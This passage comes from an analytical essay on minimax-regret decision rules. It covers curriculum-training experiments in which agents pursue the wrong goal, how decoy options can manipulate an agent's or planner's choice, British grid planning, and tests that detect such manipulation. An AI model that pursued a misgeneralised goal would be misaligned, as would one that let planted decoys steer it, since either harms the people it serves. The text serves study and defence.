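They tested the idea on three tasks in small mazes. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the mouse could learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Keys were usually scarce in training and plentiful afterwards, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting them.

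The experiment compared three training methods. Domain randomisation draws mazes from a fixed mix. The other two give the agent more practice on mazes where its estimated regret is high. Prioritised level replay stores such mazes and repeats them, while ACCEL also edits them to make similar ones. The share of mazes that distinguished the goals ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In separate runs, either none or all of the mazes did.

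Domain randomisation produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. When ACCEL had exact benchmarks, it was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, because it found the rare mazes and multiplied them.

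Maximin failed because of the zero-point problem discussed earlier. In some mazes the mouse cannot reach the cheese, so every policy scores zero. A maximin opponent picks those mazes, and the agent learns nothing useful from them. The agent's regret in those mazes is also zero, so a regret-based method does not favor them.

### When the best result is unknown

ACCEL's strongest results depended on knowing the best possible score in each maze. For the key task, the program computed this score by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests, which is practical only because the mazes are small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate that doesn't require the best possible score. It subtracts the agent's current average score in a maze from the highest score the agent has ever achieved there, so the benchmark comes only from options the agent has already found.

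This estimate worked less well than the exact benchmark, and in the key task ACCEL using the estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Chests were rare in the mazes that distinguished the goals, so the agent seldom scored highly there by chance. The estimated benchmark therefore stayed low, which made the agent's regret look small, and ACCEL gave it too little practice on the mazes it most needed. This is the same kind of error as finding h but not k, because the benchmarks were too low by different amounts and were furthest off in the cases that mattered most.

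*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also defines regret against the best policy for each training environment, and researchers are still working on better ways to estimate it. Some developers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments and instead selects tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. This method requires only a record of successes and failures. It can replace regret for choosing practice tasks, but the archive agent can't use it to measure how far g falls short under goal 2, because the agent may carry out only one plan and never learn whether that plan succeeded.

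## Who can add options and what they can make the agent choose

An agent's menu can change because hardware gets cheaper or because the agent thinks of something new. Other people can also change it, such as a supplier who makes an offer or a user who suggests a plan. Someone who wants the agent to choose a particular plan may be able to bring that about by adding a different one. A decoy option is an option that someone adds to change which of the other options the agent chooses.

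### How to build a decoy

Anderson and Zachary show that if one option is better than all the others under some goal, adding a single suitable decoy can make minimax regret choose it. The constants in their printed proof fail on some menus, but the following ones always work. Call the option that the manipulator wants the agent to choose the target, and let $k$ be the goal under which it is the sole best. Choose a positive number $D$ that is at least as large as the target's largest regret under the other goals. The decoy must then meet three conditions:

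- Under goal $k$, it beats the target by $D$.
- Under some other goal, it falls short of the benchmark by more than $D$.
- It raises no benchmark except the one for goal $k$.

Once the decoy is on the menu, the target has a regret of $D$ under goal $k$ and at most $D$ under the others. Every other existing option is worse than the target under goal $k$, so its regret there is above $D$. The decoy's regret is above $D$ under another goal. The target therefore has the smallest maximum regret, and the agent picks it.

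Suppose the archive agent can choose between g and a weaker version of f. Option g is still worth 4 under goal 1 (keeping documents) and 1 under goal 2 (finding them fast). This version of f uses a supplier's indexing software and adds no documents, and it is worth 0 under goal 1 and 2 under goal 2. The agent picks g, but the supplier wants it to pick f. Option f is the best option under goal 2 and has a regret of 4 under goal 1, so $D$ can be 4. To change the agent's choice, the supplier also offers a premium index. The index is worth 6 under goal 2 but −1 under goal 1, because it works only if the archive throws out some documents.

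| Option | Value (goal 1, goal 2) | Regrets without the decoy | Largest | Regrets with the decoy | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0, 2 | 4, 0 | 4 | 4, 4 | 4 |
| g | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| Premium index | −1, 6 | | | 5, 0 | 5 |

The agent now buys the supplier's ordinary software, f, giving up 4 points under goal 1 to gain 1 under goal 2. The gain could be much smaller. If f were worth 1.01 under goal 2, a decoy worth −1 under goal 1 and 5.01 under goal 2 would still make the agent choose f.

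A manipulator can also promote a compromise that is not the best under any goal. If an option's largest regret is $t$, under goal $j$, the manipulator can add a decoy that beats the option by $t$ under every other goal and falls more than $t$ short of the benchmark under $j$. The option's regret is then $t$ under every goal, so another option can match its largest regret only by being at least as good under every goal. One decoy can therefore make the agent choose any option that is neither dominated nor a duplicate of another. For example, if the menu also contained a plan worth 1 and 1.5, a decoy worth 0.5 and 4.5 would make the agent choose that plan. No decoy can make a dominated option rank above the option that dominates it.

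Randomising makes manipulation harder. An equal-chance lottery between g and the premium index has an expected value of 1.5 under goal 1 and 3.5 under goal 2. This is better than f under both goals, so an agent that can randomise will not choose f. But if the premium index were worth −20 under goal 1 instead of −1, even this agent would choose f with certainty.

### One project that displaces another

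A planner who chooses several projects at once faces a similar problem. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, three projects, X, Y and Z, have different costs in scenarios A, B and C. Their effects add up, so no project makes another more or less useful. The table gives net savings, which are the costs with their signs reversed.

| Selection | Net saving (A, B, C) | Largest regret if Z is available | Largest regret if it is not |
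|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| X | 1, 1, −1 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | −1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0, −3, 2 | 6 | |
| X and Y | 0, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| X and Z | 1, −2, 1 | 5 | |
| Y and Z | −1, −1, 4 | 4 | |
| All three | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | |

The planner selects X and Y when Z is unavailable, but Y alone when Z is available. Adding Z raises the best possible saving in scenario C from 2 to 4, which Y and Z achieve together. This adds 2 to the regret of every other selection in C. The largest regret for X and Y rises from 1 to 3. The regret for Y alone in C rises from 0 to only 2, which is no higher than its regret in A.

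The company behind X therefore loses its contract because of a project that nobody will build. A competitor could submit Z just to stop X. If the planner gave the scenarios equal weight, X and Y would win with or without Z, since X saves 1 in total across the three scenarios, Y saves 3 and Z loses 1.

The result can also depend on which decisions the planner groups together. In another of their examples, two identical projects each cost 3 in one scenario and save 4 in the other. If the planner assesses each project separately, the largest regret is 3 for approving it and 4 for rejecting it, so the planner approves both. If the planner assesses them together, the largest regret is 6 for approving both, 4 for approving one and 8 for rejecting both, so the planner approves only one. Someone who decides how to group the projects can therefore change the result without adding a project.

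### Least worst regret in British network planning

Anderson and Zachary had in mind the planning of Britain's high-voltage electricity network. Transmission companies propose upgrades, and a central planner recommends which should go ahead. The planner has long used minimax regret, also called least worst regret, for part of this work. Since the Energy Act 2023, the planner has been the National Energy System Operator (NESO).

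NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025) describes a method in which planners first find the best set of upgrades, and the best year for each, in every scenario separately. An upgrade is "critical" if its best year is the earliest possible one in at least one scenario. If the scenarios disagree, the planners use least worst regret to decide whether to aim for the earliest date or allow a delay of up to three years. In NESO's worked example, there are two critical upgrades and four combinations of decisions. The largest regret is £15 million for delaying both, and £51 million, £102 million and £153 million for the other combinations. The planners would therefore delay both, and would still do so if any one of the other combinations were removed.

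The screening might not stop a decoy. It removes upgrades that are not worth building in any scenario, but those could not have set a benchmark. A decoy is outstanding in one scenario, so it could pass. NESO looks more closely at upgrades that are justified in only one scenario, which might expose a decoy if the planners also examine upgrades they do not intend to recommend.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved this method on 15 April 2026 in its *Approval of the Second Transitional Centralised Strategic Network Plan (tCSNP2) Refresh Methodology* (2026). NESO published the resulting plan on 30 June, according to SP Energy Networks' *Beyond 2030* (2026). NESO's *The future for Great Britain’s electricity infrastructure for the 2030’s and beyond* says the plan recommends developing 43 projects for the 2030s. Under the approved method, least worst regret is unnecessary when the earliest date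 is best for an upgrade in every scenario, so it may not have affected all 43 projects.

A full successor plan, due by December 2028, will use a different method for electricity. In NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), planners compare whole network designs by net present value under one chosen pathway for the energy system, and may then test the result against other pathways. With a single scenario, the option with the least regret is the most valuable one, so a decoy of the kind described above has no effect.

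However, an earlier step in the new method depends on the menu. The planners rank the designs separately on environment, community, deliverability and operability, and shortlist those that are, for example, in the top five on all four. A new design could push another out of the top five for environment, yet miss the shortlist itself because it ranks too low on deliverability. NESO assembles the designs, so a company could do this only indirectly, through the upgrades it submits.

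NESO reconsidered least worst regret for reasons unrelated to decoys. The Energy Networks Association describes the rule as risk-averse and says it may be unsuitable once planners move from several scenarios to one pathway and have to invest ahead of need. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, a report for NESO whose contributors include Zachary, found the rule "sub-optimal" for the new plan. They tested it on 32 combinations of five upgrades, using data representative of an earlier assessment. The rule chose all five upgrades, but dropped one when they raised the cost of that combination in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%. A company that can influence cost estimates may therefore be able to change the rule's choice without adding a decoy.

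Palmer and colleagues recommend calculating expected costs under many sets of scenario probabilities and counting how often each combination is best. After the £10 million change, the combination without the dropped upgrade was best in 57% of cases and the full set in about 42%. The top-ranked combination also changed under this method, but the percentages showed that the decision was close.

Choosing the combination that is most often best would create a new kind of menu dependence. Suppose someone added a close variant of the leading combination, and the variant took 20 of the leader's 57 percentage points. The leader would fall to 37%, and the full set would take first place with 42%, although the variant had only 20%. Palmer and colleagues also advise checking how the preferred option performs where it is not the best. That check would show that the old leader was still nearly as good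 as its variant.

Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could game least worst regret, but they describe no case in which one did. The concerns raised by regulators and experts are about the scenarios. NESO's *Methodology Review* reports that Ofgem worried in 2016 that one scenario, "Gone Green", could make the rule recommend unnecessary projects. Anderson and Zachary also examined a 2015 recommendation on how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The analysis covered 19 scenarios, but the two most extreme alone determined the recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Similarly, someone who could add a candidate goal to the archive agent's list might influence the agent as much as someone who could add a plan. Maximin would not prevent this, because it also depends on the worst case.

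### Checking the options that set the benchmarks

A decoy affects the benchmarks only if the agent believes it could carry out the decoy. The manipulator must therefore find a plan that is outstanding under one of the agent's candidate goals, or convince the agent that it has such a plan. Lying about a decoy is less risky for the manipulator than lying about the target. If the supplier exaggerates what its ordinary software can do, the archive will find out after buying it. But nobody will buy the premium index, which is the decoy, and discover that it would have been worth 3 under goal 2 instead of the claimed 6.

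The agent can protect itself by checking options it does not intend to choose, but it only needs to check the ones that set benchmarks. With two candidate goals, there are at most two of these at a time. If one fails the check, the agent must check the next best option. In the archive example, the premium index changes the choice only if it is worth more than 5 under goal 2. If tests show that it is worth less, the agent goes back to g. If the agent can't test the claim, it can compare what it would choose with and without the premium index, and ask the developers when the choices differ.

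British planners are introducing checks of this kind for other reasons. The new planning method rejects infeasible upgrades before it compares designs. Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) also required NESO to submit, by 30 October 2026, a process for working out credible delivery dates for proposed upgrades. NESO and Ofgem must also agree on how to check the dates companies submit and what to do when a date fails. A company could otherwise make an upgrade look better by promising it too early. These checks would not exclude a genuine project that a company submits only to displace another.

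If developers fixed the benchmarks in advance, decoys would not work, because a new offer could not change the benchmarks. If an agent instead keeps every option it has ever had in its comparison set, the supplier could offer the premium index for one day and influence the agent's choices long afterwards. Gulko and Leung cite experiments in which "phantom" decoys similarly influence people's choices, even though people only remember the decoys as recent options.

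### Measuring regret from the mean or the median

Anderson and Zachary suggest median regret as a possible defence against gaming. The result about decoys also holds for mean regret, because an extreme enough decoy can move the average as far as the manipulator likes. It does not hold in general for median regret, because a single new option can move the median only a limited distance, however extreme its values are.

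This protection depends on how many options there are. If the archive agent has only f and g, adding the premium index makes it choose f under median regret too. Now suppose it also has two plans worth (3, 0) and (2, 0). The table shows its choice from these four plans after different additions.

| Added plans | Minimax regret | Mean regret | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | g | g | g |
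| One worth (−1, 6) | f | g | g |
| One worth (−9, 12) | f | f | g |
| Three worth (−1, 6) | f | f | f |

On this menu, no single decoy can make f beat g under median regret. After any one addition, the median is between 2 and 3 under goal 1 and between 0 and 1 under goal 2. Option f therefore falls at least 2 points short under goal 1, while g never falls short under either goal. But adding three copies of the premium index changes the choice. Ordinary minimax regret ignores copies because they do not raise a benchmark further. A manipulator who faces median regret needs more decoys instead of a more extreme one, and producing slight variations of a plan may be easy.

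Median regret also offers less protection when a planner can select any combination of independent projects. Each selection then has an opposite, made up of all the projects it leaves out, and their costs always add up to the same total. This makes the costs symmetrical, so the median equals the mean. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, mean regret selects no projects when Z is available but selects X and Y when it is not, so median regret must do the same.

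### When the added option is a real opportunity

A defender of menu dependence can reply that a genuine decoy gives the agent useful information. If the premium index works, the archive could reach 6 under goal 2, so both f and g fall further short of what is possible than the agent had thought. The agent would have switched to f if it had discovered the premium index itself, and the supplier's motive doesn't change what the archive can achieve.

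This reply is reasonable but incomplete. If switching to f is right when the agent finds the plan by chance, it is hard to see why it would be wrong when a supplier describes the same plan honestly. But critics will object to both switches, because the new plan makes f no better than it was.

The supplier, however, has chosen which options to reveal. Suppose the archive could also make a bulk purchase of documents, worth 9 under goal 1 and −3 under goal 2. If the agent knows about both the bulk purchase and the premium index, the largest regrets are 9 for f, 5 for g, 10 for the premium index and 9 for the bulk purchase, so it picks g. A supplier who wants to sell indexing software has no reason to mention the bulk purchase. The supplier can tell the agent only the truth and still lead it to a choice that it would not make if it knew all its options.

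This is another reason for the agent to search separately under each goal. If it has already searched thoroughly, an honest offer can raise a benchmark only by making something new possible. The defender's reply is strongest in that case, because the menu reflects what the archive can do rather than what a supplier chose to mention.

### What decoy experiments can show about an AI agent

A tester could check whether an agent is open to this kind of manipulation by offering it decoys and seeing whether its choices change. Most research on decoys uses dominated ones, such as the worse pen in the experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, but adding a dominated option doesn't change which of the other options minimax regret selects. If adding one changes a language model's choices, that is therefore not evidence that the model uses minimax regret. The model might be using maximin safety, or be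 sensitive to the number or order of the options.

A better test would use both types of decoy. The experimenter could start with f and g from the supplier example and first add a plan worth −2 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, which both f and g dominate. An agent that uses minimax regret would still choose g. Under maximin safety, f and g tie at first, but f wins once the plan is added because its smallest lead over the worst plan is 2, while g's is 1.

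The experimenter could then add the premium index. An agent that uses minimax regret would switch from g to f. An agent that uses maximin safety would stay with f, because the worst value under each goal has not changed. The experimenter would need to state the values and vary the order of the options. Otherwise, a language model might reasonably take the offer of a premium index as a hint that its user cares about speed.
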